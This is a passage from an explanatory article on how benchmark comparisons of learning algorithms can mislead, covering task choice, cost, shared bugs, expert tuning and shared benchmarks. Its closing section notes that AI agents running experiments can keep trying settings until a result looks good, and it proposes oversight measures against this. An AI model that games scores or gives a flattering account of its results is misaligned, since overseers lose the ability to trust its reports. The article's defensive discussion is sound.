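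The choice of tasks also affects rankings. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 robot-control datasets. In subsets of 10 to 15 datasets, a typical size for a published evaluation, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 20% to 25% of the time. With 25 datasets, this fell to about 10%. When they searched for subsets that favored particular algorithms, they found that three different algorithms could come first by a clear margin.

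Rankings also carried over poorly between sources of demonstrations. Omi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged about 0.17 between groups of datasets from people, trained policies, scripts and other sources, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. These figures are rough because most of the groups had only four to eight datasets. Orsini and colleagues had found that the best settings changed between synthetic and human demonstrations. The low agreement between sources suggests that the order of the methods changes too, even between two kinds of synthetic data.

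### Cost, shared bugs and expert tuning

Although Omi and colleagues used nearly a million hours of GPU time, most papers compare only a few methods and could afford many of these steps. Filling in the two missing cells of a two-by-two table at most doubles the cost of the original two. Computing a tuning curve requires no extra runs if the search was random. OXRL's roughly 240 runs cost about $705, and at that average price, repeating its 20-loss comparison with 39 seeds per loss would cost about $2,300. Cost is a much bigger obstacle for large language models, where one run can cost more than that whole study. The realistic option there is to run the controls on a smaller model and acknowledge that the ranking may change with size.

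A second objection is that a shared codebase gives everyone the same bugs. OXRL's seed bug, a single missing argument, affected every supervised method in the framework. But separate codebases add unintended differences. The best compromise is probably to run the full comparison in one codebase and repeat its most important result in another. Omi and colleagues did something like this when CQL, a popular offline algorithm, came last on robot control. They ran CQL's original implementation on their own datasets, and it did about as well as their tuned version, so a simple coding error is unlikely to explain the result. A simpler check for seed bugs is to confirm that two runs with different seeds end with different weights.

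The hardest objection to answer is that controlled comparisons underrate methods that work best with expert setup. A method's inventor may know that it needs an unusual learning rate schedule, or a network that isn't in the search ranges. Omi and colleagues checked their ranges by counting how often the best tenth of trials had a setting close to the edge of its range. For the typical algorithm this was hardly more common than among all trials, though for CQL it was 4.8 percentage points more common. The check can't detect a useful choice that was never in the search. Diffusion Policy, which generates robot actions by gradually removing noise, did badly in their tests, but they warn against concluding that the approach is flawed, because a related technique works well inside much larger pretrained robot models.

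Inviting inventors to submit their own settings, and reporting those results in a separate row from the equal-budget ones, would help. Users should know before choosing a method if it wins only when its inventor picks the settings, though it may still be the better method for a company that can hire the inventor.

### Shared benchmarks since 2025

Several recent projects try to build fair tuning into the benchmark. One ruleset in AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the optimizers that update a network's weights, requires a single configuration to work on nine different tasks, which removes per-task tuning as a confounder. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) examines how hard this rule is to satisfy. It found that the learning rate was consistently among the two most important settings. Where the best learning rates for two tasks don't overlap, no single value can suit both. The rule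 favors algorithms that perform well without precise tuning, so it suits users who can't tune but doesn't measure what an algorithm can achieve.

Omi and colleagues have released every trained policy with its settings, and a leaderboard that accepts outside results. They also tested whether their tuning helps on new tasks. For each of six algorithms, they took the median of the settings that had worked best on some environments and tried it on others. The interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with the software library's defaults to 0.70, while full tuning reached 0.93. A researcher without the resources to tune a baseline can therefore get about half of the benefit by using these median settings.

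That is good evidence that shared settings produce stronger baselines, but it doesn't show whether they lead to more reliable papers. One way to find out would be to repeat a count by Dodge and colleagues, who checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against a list of details they recommend reporting and found that none included everything on it.

### Comparisons run by AI agents

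AI agents can now do much of this work, which weakens the objection that careful comparisons take too much effort. An agent can port a baseline to a new codebase, run the missing experiments and tune each method's settings overnight. But it can also keep trying settings until it gets a result that looks good.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known failures of language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Checks like these expose overfitting to a single score. The best of the methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the tuning budgets were unequal, because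 the human ideas were one-shot while the agents were judged by the best of their proposals. The result shows that agents can produce useful methods. Testing whether their ideas are better than people's would require giving people the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

Agents can also produce far more comparisons than anyone can read closely, so the safeguards should not depend on an agent's account of its results. People can settle the claim, the baselines and the number of trials beforehand, and prevent the agent from accessing the final test tasks and seeds. A separate script can build the results table from the raw logs, including those from failed runs.
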